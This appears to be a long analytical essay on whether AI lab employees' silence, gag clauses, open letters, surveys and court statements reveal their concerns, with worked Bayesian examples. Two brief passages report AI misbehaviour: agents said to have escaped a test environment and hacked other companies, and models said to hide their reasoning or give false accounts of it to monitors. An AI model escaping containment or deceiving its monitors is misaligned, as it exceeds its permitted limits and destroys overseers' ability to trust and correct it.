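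The thread included a test for whether the clause had influenced a particular person. Someone in a position of trust must have said something bland when they had to make a judgement about OpenAI. Independent evidence must then have shown that they probably knew something bad that an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have let them mention. Nobody in the thread described such a case, but that is weak evidence that none existed, because most of what a former employee knows never becomes public.

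Current employees faced other pressures. By Aschenbrenner's account, he gave OpenAI's board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and the company later told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. The official reason was that he had leaked information. thezvi, who summarises Aschenbrenner's account, notes that it is only one side of the story. Colleagues who believed him would have concluded that raising a concern even inside the company could get them fired.

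Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, denied that the company discouraged talk of danger. He wrote that staff who worried about advanced AI had always been free to say so in public, provided they did not share confidential information. But he warned that product teams would stop inviting anyone to sensitive meetings who reserved the right to publicise what they heard there. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues sought her opinion before launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Both were describing the value of trust inside a company, and an employee who wants to keep that trust has a reason to be careful in public, whatever their contract allows.

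These accounts are consistent with research on ordinary workplaces. The employees in the Clayman Institute's study feared for their reputations and future jobs, which lifting a gag clause does not protect, and the Glassdoor study found only a modest rise in criticism after the state laws. Former AI researchers form a small community and expect to work together again, so there is little reason to think lifting the clause had a larger effect on them in the short run. None of this research measured how often lab employees with serious concerns make them public.

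Barnes mentioned an idea of Christiano's that would make silence more informative. Labs would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development if a model became too capable, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions. Suppose ten employees know that a marked statement is false, and each independently has a 30% chance of objecting. The chance that none of them objects is 0.7^10, or about 3%. An outsider who initially thought the statement had a 50% chance of being false could lower that to about 3% after seeing no objections, as long as nobody objects to true statements. But if all ten distrusted the promise of anonymity, they would all stay silent, and their silence would be very weak evidence that the statement was true.

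## Surveys, open letters and sworn statements

If contracts and fear keep lab staff quiet, they should say more when they can speak anonymously, alongside many colleagues, or in evidence to a court. Since 2021 they have had several such opportunities, which they have used mainly to say that the technology is dangerous, less often to criticise an employer, and rarely to reveal facts the public did not know. Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers, who may differ from the colleagues who said nothing.

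### Surveys

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at MIRI, two university centres and a grantmaking foundation. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, but answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

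The survey was too small to describe any one lab. Only 27 respondents named their employer, and none named DeepMind. But the results suggest that it is easy to misjudge what silent colleagues think. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the risk from too little safety research above 10%. Of the 19 respondents from this group, 11 (58%) did. People who gave high estimates also left more written comments, so the comments alone would have made the group seem more alarmed than it was.

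OpenAI's nondisparagement clause would hardly have affected these answers, since an estimate of AI risk is not criticism of a company. Learning what the clause and other pressures hide requires asking employees about their own workplaces. AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees, has invited all staff at six labs (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta) to answer such questions in an anonymous survey. The questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them from doing so and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, even the one about their employer. To keep outsiders from taking part, AIWI includes trivial questions that only someone inside the companies could answer.

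AIWI has promised a report but does not compare or rank companies, so the results will probably not show which labs' staff feel freest to speak. Employees who answer a survey from a group that helps whistleblowers are also likely to have more to report than those who ignore it.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported another survey, by the marketing agency Movchan, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. These reasons resemble those that former OpenAI staff have given, but the 82% is weak evidence about the labs because "AI workers" is a much larger group than the staff of a few leading companies. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so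 an engineer who once kept quiet about an exaggerated product claim would count.

In March 2024, two months before OpenAI's exit terms became public, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on the concerns of workers at leading AI companies. One of the report's authors told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". People who took employees' public silence for calm that May had overlooked these signs of private worry.

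### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release of its former staff, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn*, which thezvi reprinted in full. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four promises:

- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it through vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
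- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. Two of the seven former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, although the company had just emailed most former staff to say they were free to criticise it. They may have distrusted the wording of the emails, or feared consequences that their contracts didn't mention.

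Seven people are at most 1.4% of the more than 500 former OpenAI employees on the list that accompanied the canary proposal. We can't assume the rest were content, because the fourth promise the letter asked for put off some people who worried about AI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the letter "a serious error" and thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they saw fit. He would have accepted a narrower promise that protected discussion of risk without confidential material. thezvi supported the first three promises but thought the fourth went too far.

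Signing the letter also did not mean that the signer had something to disclose. Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed because he thought any lab trying to build artificial general intelligence should have to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

### Why the whistleblowers gave so few specifics

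Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, sympathized with the signers but was frustrated by how little they disclosed. They spoke of recklessness and possible extinction, but he found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He also wrote that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products and decisions, or describe what safe development would look like.

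A sceptic can also infer from the lack of detail in critics' public statements that they know nothing damaging. This second argument from silence is in one way stronger than the argument from a lack of criticism. Someone who has publicly called an employer reckless has already accepted a good deal of personal risk, so shyness and loyalty are less likely to explain what they leave out.

The signers replied in the letter itself that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies involved. OpenAI's release had lifted nondisparagement terms, not these agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, explained that OpenAI had once threatened new staff, in their agreements, with the loss of vested equity if it fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had recently withdrawn that threat, but it could still fire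 and sue an employee who disclosed confidential information.

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular whistleblower knows a serious fact the public does not. If a whistleblower who knew such a fact would reveal it 70% of the time, hearing no specifics should lower the outsider's estimate to 23%. If a confidentiality agreement reduces that 70% to 10%, the estimate should fall only to 47%. In that case, the missing detail is almost no evidence that the whistleblower has nothing to tell, and it is no evidence that they do.

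The reply answers only part of what Newton said. No confidentiality agreement stops a researcher from explaining what a careful lab would do, though the signers could fairly say that they were asking for the right to speak, not writing a safety plan. Confidentiality also did not keep everyone from giving details. Around the same time, Leopold Aschenbrenner said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had broken its promise to give the superalignment team 20% of its computing power. That was probably among the easier things to disclose, because the promise was already public, whereas a fault in an unreleased model is harder to describe without revealing secrets.

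### Pacing the Frontier

Many more people signed the next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of several competing labs published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

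The letter's signers neither asked anyone to slow down yet nor accused any company of carelessness. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter is therefore good evidence of what staff think about the technology, but it offers little evidence of what they think of their employers.

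On the first day, the public list had 1,134 signers, according to the copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of what share of staff had signed by that first evening.

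| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Staff according to LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares are rough. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs, and counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. The search can count a person twice, which may partly explain why his totals are higher than akrolsmir's. Some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. The staff totals include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. thezvi thinks far more than 4% of the field's best-known people signed.

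Signing took little courage at some of these companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of these two companies who signed were agreeing with management, and a few may have signed for that reason.

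Company endorsement does not explain the whole pattern, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267, nearly a quarter, still withheld their names. Some may have worried about managers at companies that had not endorsed the letter, and others about future employers or online abuse. By comparison, four of the five current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 were anonymous.

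### Why signing together is easier

A company that can easily fire one critic can't fire a thousand employees and keep operating. If a company would punish no more than five signers of a letter, chosen at random, each signer would face up to a 38% chance of punishment on a letter with 13 signers, and less than half a percent on one with 1,134. Having many signers also makes it harder for managers and colleagues to treat any one of them as an eccentric or a traitor.

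The other benefit of a public list is that it shows worried employees, who may assume that everyone else is content, that others share their concern. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would create "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees made the same point in a letter about military AI. They wrote that the government was trying to play the companies off against each other, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

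Organisers usually have to choose wording that nobody strongly objects to if they want many signatures. thezvi considers *Pacing the Frontier* close to the strongest text that so many senior people would have signed. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it far too soft. He pointed out that the opening line says only that a good future "is not guaranteed", while experts dispute whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation.

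The personal comments that some signers added show that people with different views signed the same request. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for misaligned AI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy shared with superintelligent machines. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment, so all outsiders know about most of them is that they could accept the wording.

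### What a missing signature reveals

Most lab employees did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and it is tempting to conclude that most were not worried. The arithmetic does not support this. If a share s of a company's staff signed, and a share p is worried, then at least p − s of the staff are worried people who did not sign. The share of worried people among those who did not sign is therefore at least:

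(p − s) ÷ (1 − s)

When few employees sign an open letter, outsiders can learn a lot about the signers but hardly anything about everyone else. Suppose an outsider believed before the letter that 60% of Anthropic's staff were worried about losing control of AI. Since 9.8% signed, the estimate for those who did not sign could fall no lower than 56%, even if every signer was worried. With the same starting estimate for Google DeepMind, where 1.9% signed, it could fall no lower than 59%.

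People also had reasons not to sign other than a lack of worry. Some probably didn't see the letter in time. Others may have disliked involving the US government or thought the wording too weak. Achiam didn't sign *A Right to Warn*, but it would have been wrong to conclude that he was relaxed about AI, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later.

thezvi noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing from the list. It would be odd if nobody there shared a worry so common at its competitors. More likely, the silence of xAI's staff had a shared cause, such as a hostile management or the lack of anyone to pass the letter around, and it should not count as hundreds of separate opinions.

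### What people add when they speak alone

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was among the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Six weeks later he resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His signature in July had not shown how strongly he felt.

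TechSpot quotes Coxon as saying that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the danger but raced ahead because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. He added that senior employees worried more than junior ones. This is one man's impression of thousands of people, though he had worked at both companies, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed his warning while still employed there. Hubinger put the risk at around 10%. The figure shocked the public in 2026, but Fortune (2026) noted that machine learning researchers in general had given a similar one in 2022, when the typical respondent to a survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI.

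Employees express their strongest concerns when they talk to journalists anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

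These disclosures include criticism of employers and facts from inside the labs, which the letters mostly lacked. They suggest that confidentiality and fear of managers still keep staff from saying a good deal in public. They cannot show how many employees agree. Two dozen people are about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 staff that LinkedIn lists for the two companies, and some of the sources may not have been employees. People who are satisfied with their company's safety work also have less reason to call a reporter. The disclosures of 2026 don't settle Newton's question about 2024 either, because the models they describe did not exist then.

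### Statements to a court

On 11 April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court arguments or information. The former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to it, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Most had worked on AI safety or policy.

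Seven of the 12 were not among the eight former employees who had criticised the company in May and June 2024, so there were at least 15 named critics within a year of the release. That is still far fewer than the 67 expected in the earlier example if 30% of 500 former employees were gravely concerned.

OpenAI had publicly announced that it would restructure its business, so former staff could criticize the plan in the brief without disclosing any secrets. The old nondisparagement clause would have forbidden this criticism, though a confidentiality agreement would have allowed most of it. The brief is therefore the kind of speech one would expect the release from the clause to allow, although at least two of the 12, Daniel Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, had never been under the clause.

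Todor Markov went further in a three-page declaration signed under penalty of perjury. He accused Altman of lying to staff about the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter, its public promise to put safety and humanity's benefit first, a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic employees without restraining the company. OpenAI did not directly address what he said about Altman, but said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same.

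Markov had motives both to accuse OpenAI and to protect it. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. People rarely invent accusations that could cost them their savings, so his stake makes his sincerity more believable, though he could still be wrong about what Altman knew.

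The 12 chose to take part, so they are not necessarily representative, even though the threat of perjury makes people more careful about what they say. The lawyer who filed their motion, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, was already representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees in 2024. Witnesses under subpoena would be a better test of silence, because lawyers choose them for what they are likely to know, whether or not they want to speak, and even those who have kept quiet for years have to answer.

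### Insiders who defend their labs

Some insiders have spoken favourably, and their testimony needs the same scrutiny. Nanda's is among the most credible because he had just signed, by name, a letter that most current employees would sign only anonymously. He was evidently not afraid of annoying a lab, yet he said he had no specific criticism to make, though he could speak only for what he had seen. In 2026, OpenAI employees called for a slowdown under their own names, which partly supports Achiam's assurance that staff were free to discuss AI risk.

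Several of OpenAI's critics have joined Anthropic. Jan Leike, William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Markov all worked there when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so they were evidently still worried about AI. Their choice suggests that they thought it was a better place to work on the problem, though the job also gives them a salary and a reason to think well of the company. Among the people Mills interviewed, too, some believed that researchers could find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

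The largest show of support for any lab came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The great majority of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Newton observed that their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company carried on as a conventional startup. Aschenbrenner later said that there had been pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should go, but refused to sign because the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. thezvi concluded that many people had probably signed to protect themselves, so the approval rate of about 95% did not show how many believed what they had signed.

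## How the 2024 disclosures should have changed earlier conclusions

Before May 2024, outsiders could take some comfort from the silence of OpenAI's former staff. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, aysja wrote that the concealment clause had made this silence "easy to misinterpret" as a lack of serious criticism. After Kelsey Piper reported the contract, anyone who had drawn a conclusion from the silence needed to revise it. They could err by revising it too little, or by deciding that the former staff must have been alarmed all along.

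### Undoing an earlier update

In May 2024, outsiders learned that former employees who were worried about risk had been likely to stay silent all along. Outsiders should then have stopped treating former employees' silence as a sign that they weren't worried, but the disclosures were not evidence that they were.

Bayes' rule turns this into a short calculation:

corrected odds = current odds ÷ likelihood ratio used earlier × correct likelihood ratio

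The division removes the earlier update, and the multiplication then applies whatever update the silence still justifies. For the single former employee in the earlier example, the probability of a grave concern rises from 0.21 to 0.29, just below the outsider's starting probability of 0.30. It does not rise above 0.30 because a clause that binds everyone alike does not make silence a sign of concern.

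The size of the correction depends on how much a person had relied on the silence, and someone who drew no conclusion from it has nothing to correct. Few people remember what likelihood ratio they used, if they used one at all, so it may be easier to start again and ask what they would have believed if they had never thought about the former staff.

The correction also does not affect any other evidence. Jan Leike published his criticisms of OpenAI on the same Friday as Piper's report, and many readers must have learned of both at once. His criticisms were new evidence that someone inside had been worried, while learning about the contract only removed some earlier evidence that others had not been worried.

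People are not very good at this kind of correction. Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), in *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, tested what happens when favourable information turns out to be false. In the first of three experiments, 253 American students read about a fictitious state senator and rated how warmly they felt towards him on a ten-point scale. Students who read only his biography gave him 6.6 on average. Those who also read a news story crediting him with a bill for free college tuition gave him 7.1. A third group read the story and then a correction explaining that the newspaper had confused him with another senator of the same surname. They gave him 5.8, well below the rating from students who had never heard of the bill, although the mistake was the newspaper's.

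Cobb and colleagues think that people try to subtract the influence of the false story and overestimate how large it was. Earlier studies had found the opposite for damaging stories, which kept hurting politicians after a correction. The students may also have liked the senator less because they could now compare him with the bill's real sponsor. And people expect little of politicians, so the result may apply better to companies that the public already distrusts. Still, the result suggests that someone who was reassured by the silence could easily end up more suspicious than the contract alone would justify.

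### Twenty silent people

Outsiders usually argue that many people have left a lab and hardly any of them complain, which sounds much more convincing than an argument about one former employee.

Suppose that 20 people have left a lab and none has criticised it. An outsider wants to compare the hypothesis that 30% of the people who leave are gravely concerned with the hypothesis that 5% are. Concerned people criticise the lab with probability 0.40 if they are free to and 0.04 if a clause binds them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nobody else criticises it.

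If everyone is free to speak and 30% are concerned, the chance that any one person says nothing is 1 − 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.88, and the chance that all 20 say nothing is 0.88^20, or about 0.078. If 5% are concerned, the chance is 0.98 for one person and about 0.668 for all 20. The silence is about 8.6 times as probable if 5% are concerned as it is if 30% are. An outsider who began with even odds between the two would give the 30% hypothesis a probability of 0.10 after observing the silence.

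If the outsider knows that a clause binds all 20 people, the probability of complete silence becomes 0.785 under the more worrying hypothesis and 0.961 under the less worrying one. The ratio in favor of the less worrying hypothesis falls to 1.2 to 1, and the more worrying one still has a probability of 0.45.

In the third case, an outsider suspects a clause but isn't sure, and assumes an even chance that everyone at the lab is bound by one. The probability of complete silence is then the average of the figures for free and bound employees, which is 0.432 if 30% are concerned and 0.814 if 5% are. Silence is therefore 1.9 times as likely if 5% are concerned, which leaves a probability of 0.35 that 30% are.

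The outsider who had assumed that everyone was free to speak should multiply the odds of the more worrying hypothesis by about seven after learning that the contract exists. The outsider who had suspected a clause should multiply them by only about 1.5, which brings both to 0.45.

### Why a shared cause matters more than numbers

In the third case, there is a 50% chance that all 20 people are under the clause and a 50% chance that none is. The ratio is only 1.9 to 1, because it's possible that nobody was free to speak. If the clause had instead applied to each person independently, with the same 50% chance, about ten would be free and their silence would still count as evidence, so the ratio would be 3.1 to 1.

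The difference grows with the size of the group. The table gives the ratio by which complete silence favours the calmer hypothesis.

| Silent former employees | All free | Even chance that one contract binds them all | All bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 217 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 47,000 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

An outsider who is sure that everyone is free to speak would treat the silence of 100 people as near proof. If the outsider instead allows an even chance of a shared contract, 100 silent people provide little more evidence than 20. Even a 1% chance of a shared contract lowers the ratio for 100 people from 47,000 to about 47.

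Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police line-ups. They assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the police run the line-up badly, for instance by making the suspect stand out, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. With a 50% starting probability of guilt and a 1% chance of a bad line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness lowers it, because unanimity among so many suggests a bad line-up. They note that under ancient Jewish law, a court acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously found him guilty.

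The same reversal happens with employees if nobody would ever break the clause. If there is an even chance that they signed such a contract, their silence favours the calmer hypothesis most when there are around 20 of them, and then only by about 1.5 to 1. With 100 people the ratio drops to 1.1 to 1, because a group that large would probably include somebody willing to complain if free to do so, which means its silence is probably due to the contract.

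Complete silence is therefore a clue that a contract exists. In the example with 20 people, if the outsider also considers the two hypotheses about concern equally likely, the silence raises the probability of a shared contract from 0.50 to 0.70. Some people who followed the departures from OpenAI noticed that former staff repeatedly didn't answer when asked whether they had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and guessed that they had signed one that forbade mentioning it.

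A shared cause other than a contract, such as a common habit of politeness, could keep most former staff quiet whether or not they had signed anything. So when outsiders learned in May 2024 that OpenAI had freed its former staff to speak, that alone did not justify moving back to the "all free" column.

### Does a gag clause show that a company has something to hide?

Outsiders need a reason other than the silence to become more worried than they were before considering it. The usual reason is that a company would not try so hard to prevent criticism unless it had something to hide. This treats the non-disparagement clause as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often companies with something to hide use such clauses than other companies do.

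Suppose that 60% of labs with many worried staff use an ordinary nondisparagement clause, and 50% of other labs do. Finding the clause would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and would raise the probability that a lab has many worried staff from 0.45, the corrected estimate based on silence, to about 0.50. A rarer term can be more informative. If 6% of labs with many worried staff threatened vested equity and 3% of other labs did, the ratio would be 2, and the probability would rise from 0.45 to 0.62. These percentages are invented, but they show why the threat to equity matters more to this argument than the promise not to criticise.

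There is some evidence that companies in trouble try to buy their employees' loyalty. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that firms gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. An employee with options loses money if a scandal lowers the share price. Fortune (2017) summarised the figures, which come from 663 firms that faced litigation over their accounts between 1996 and 2011. During the alleged misreporting, these firms issued 14% more options than firms that nobody had accused, and they cut their option grants by 32% when it stopped. Firms that no insider exposed had granted 78% more options than those that whistleblowers exposed.

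Discussing the study in print, Sloan (2016) called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Even if Call and colleagues are right about the motive, honest firms also grant options, so a 14% difference would be a poor way to tell which firms are dishonest. A gag clause is weak evidence for the same reason when many companies use one.

The rival explanation is that lawyers copy these terms from one contract to the next. A startup founder who took part in the later discussion about Anthropic had received severance agreement templates from an investor's personnel department and a law firm. Both contained a nondisparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement confidential. Bishara, Martin and Thomas (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants*, found that an earlier noncompete clause strongly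 predicted another in later contracts for chief executives. Chief executives' noncompete clauses differ from lab employees' nondisparagement clauses, but the finding fits the idea that companies reuse existing wording.

OpenAI's history supports the lawyers' explanation for the nondisparagement clause. The company was using such terms by 2017, so it cannot have introduced them to hide problems with models it built years later. The threat to vested equity is harder to explain this way because such threats are so unusual. A template also cannot explain the pressure on people who hesitated to sign, which Gizmodo, summarising Vox's documents, called "a pattern of high-pressure tactics".

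Somebody at OpenAI evidently wanted those signatures, though it is less clear why. The same document waived the employee's right to sue, and most companies would like such a waiver whether or not they fear criticism. Even if managers cared mainly about criticism, they may have disliked it without having any secret to protect. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* recalled that Sam Altman had apparently tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board because she had criticised the company in a policy paper. That paper was public, so the episode, if the commenter described it correctly, suggests a dislike of criticism in general.

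The equity threat is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI wanted to control what former staff said, and a reason to treat its assurances about itself more cautiously. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's safety work was bad. An outsider could reasonably have been somewhat more worried in June 2024 than before they first considered the silence, but only because of the threat and the way OpenAI enforced it.

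### Bland and favourable remarks

Some former staff under nondisparagement clauses did talk about their old employers, and outsiders had to decide how much to discount those comments. A clause that forbids criticism can lead people who would have been critical to say something harmless instead, though it does not oblige them to praise the company.

Suppose a journalist asks a former employee about a lab and the employee has to give some answer. The chances of each answer might look like this:

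| Answer | Concerned and free | Concerned and bound | Not concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0 |
| A bland remark | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Praise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If an outsider starts with a probability of 0.30 that an employee is gravely concerned, a bland remark lowers it to 0.23 if the employee is free to criticize the company, but raises it to 0.42 if the employee is bound not to, because people who want to complain and can't are likely to say something bland instead. Praise lowers the estimate in both cases, to 0.04 if the employee is free and 0.08 if bound. Outsiders should therefore discount bland answers heavily and praise only a little, unless they think that concerned people often praise a company to protect their equity or their friends.

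This applies when somebody has asked a question. A former employee who writes a neutral post about some other subject has not avoided anything.

Outsiders should be much more suspicious of the overall balance of opinion than of any single favourable remark. Suppose that 30 of 100 former employees are gravely concerned, and that 7 of the other 70 praise the company in public. If everyone is free to speak, about 12 criticise it publicly, and 7 of the 19 public opinions are favourable. If a non-disparagement clause reduces the critics to about one, 7 of the 8 are favourable. All seven admirers may be sincere, but anyone who counts public opinions will underestimate how many former employees are gravely concerned.

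Mild criticism from someone bound by such an agreement may also reflect stronger concern than it expresses. When people were discussing who was still under OpenAI's agreement, one commenter wondered whether Geoffrey Irving was saying only as much as he thought he could get away with. Irving had never signed, so his words could be taken at face value, but the worry was reasonable until that was known.

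Neel Nanda's case shows how discounting an employee's reassurance might have worked in practice. In June 2024 he said, in a statement thezvi reprinted, that he had nothing to warn about, including at Anthropic, a former employer. He later disclosed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed nondisparagement agreement in return for cash when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He asked to be released from it only after other people had begun to discuss such agreements, so he was still bound by it when he wrote the June statement.

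The clause barred both sides from making "any disparaging or untrue remark", and a second clause required them to keep the agreement's existence confidential. Nanda could still make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law and report crimes and regulatory breaches to the authorities. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. He negotiated changes to other parts of the agreement but did not object to the concealed non-disparagement clause, and he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

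After Anthropic released a former employee from his nondisparagement agreement, he wrote that he didn't "really have anything too disparaging to say" and would seriously consider going back. But he raised a substantial concern about Anthropic's willingness to push AI capabilities forward and so intensify the race between labs, and thought it should at least explain its position publicly. He also disliked concealed nondisparagement agreements in general.

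An outsider who had known about the clause in June would have been right to discount his statement slightly, because he had left something out, though it was not a scandal. His case is also weak evidence against the idea that a concealed clause shows a company has something to hide, although one researcher who spent six months at a company may not know its worst problems.

### What Anthropic disclosed in mid-2024

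Anthropic was the natural test of whether outsiders could infer one lab's practices from another's. Several of its leaders had come from OpenAI, and it presented itself as the more careful company. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements that they could not disclose. He said it had offered at least one of them a significant financial incentive to sign, but he did not know of any threat to vested equity.

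Several people replied that they had signed nothing of the kind. One full-time employee had reread their contract a few days earlier and found no such term. Another current employee and a person who had left in June 2023 said that nobody had offered them one.

Someone then pointed out that OpenAI's clause had been in the exit papers, which current employees had not seen. Current Anthropic employees could honestly say their contracts had no such clause whether or not the company put one in its exit papers, so their replies were almost no evidence about exit terms.

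The reply from the person who had left was more useful, but only as evidence against the idea that Anthropic made everyone sign. Suppose an outsider thought it equally likely that Anthropic asked half of its departing employees to sign and that it asked none. A report from one randomly chosen former employee who had not been asked would lower the probability of the first from 50% to 33%. If the first possibility were instead that Anthropic asked one in ten, the same report would lower it only to 47%. Anyone whose agreement had to be kept secret could not have replied truthfully without breaking it, so the replies were bound to make the practice look rarer than it was.

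In July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in a statement that appears in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He posted from a new account, but Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that the statement gave the company's position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing these terms from its standard documents since 1 June because it had come to see their routine use as conflicting with its mission.

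McCandlish promised that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could mention the clause. Habryka rejected this, saying that the agreements he knew of had explicitly forbidden signers from mentioning it, and Nanda said the same of his own agreement.

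McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had used confidential nondisparagement agreements, only saying that everyone could now talk about them. The company would continue to honour its other obligations, such as those under mutual agreements. Nanda had asked whether it would still enforce existing clauses on subjects other than safety. Anthropic released him completely, but he thought its position on other former employees remained unclear.

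McCandlish's answer didn't tell outsiders how many people had signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, which would explain why some people had left without signing anything. It would also mean the clause covered the leavers most likely to hold a grievance. Allowing signers to mention the clause would not necessarily reveal all of them. Someone who had left a different startup had negotiated the right to mention a similar agreement, but rarely did because it seldom seemed relevant.

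### What outsiders could have inferred about other labs in June 2024

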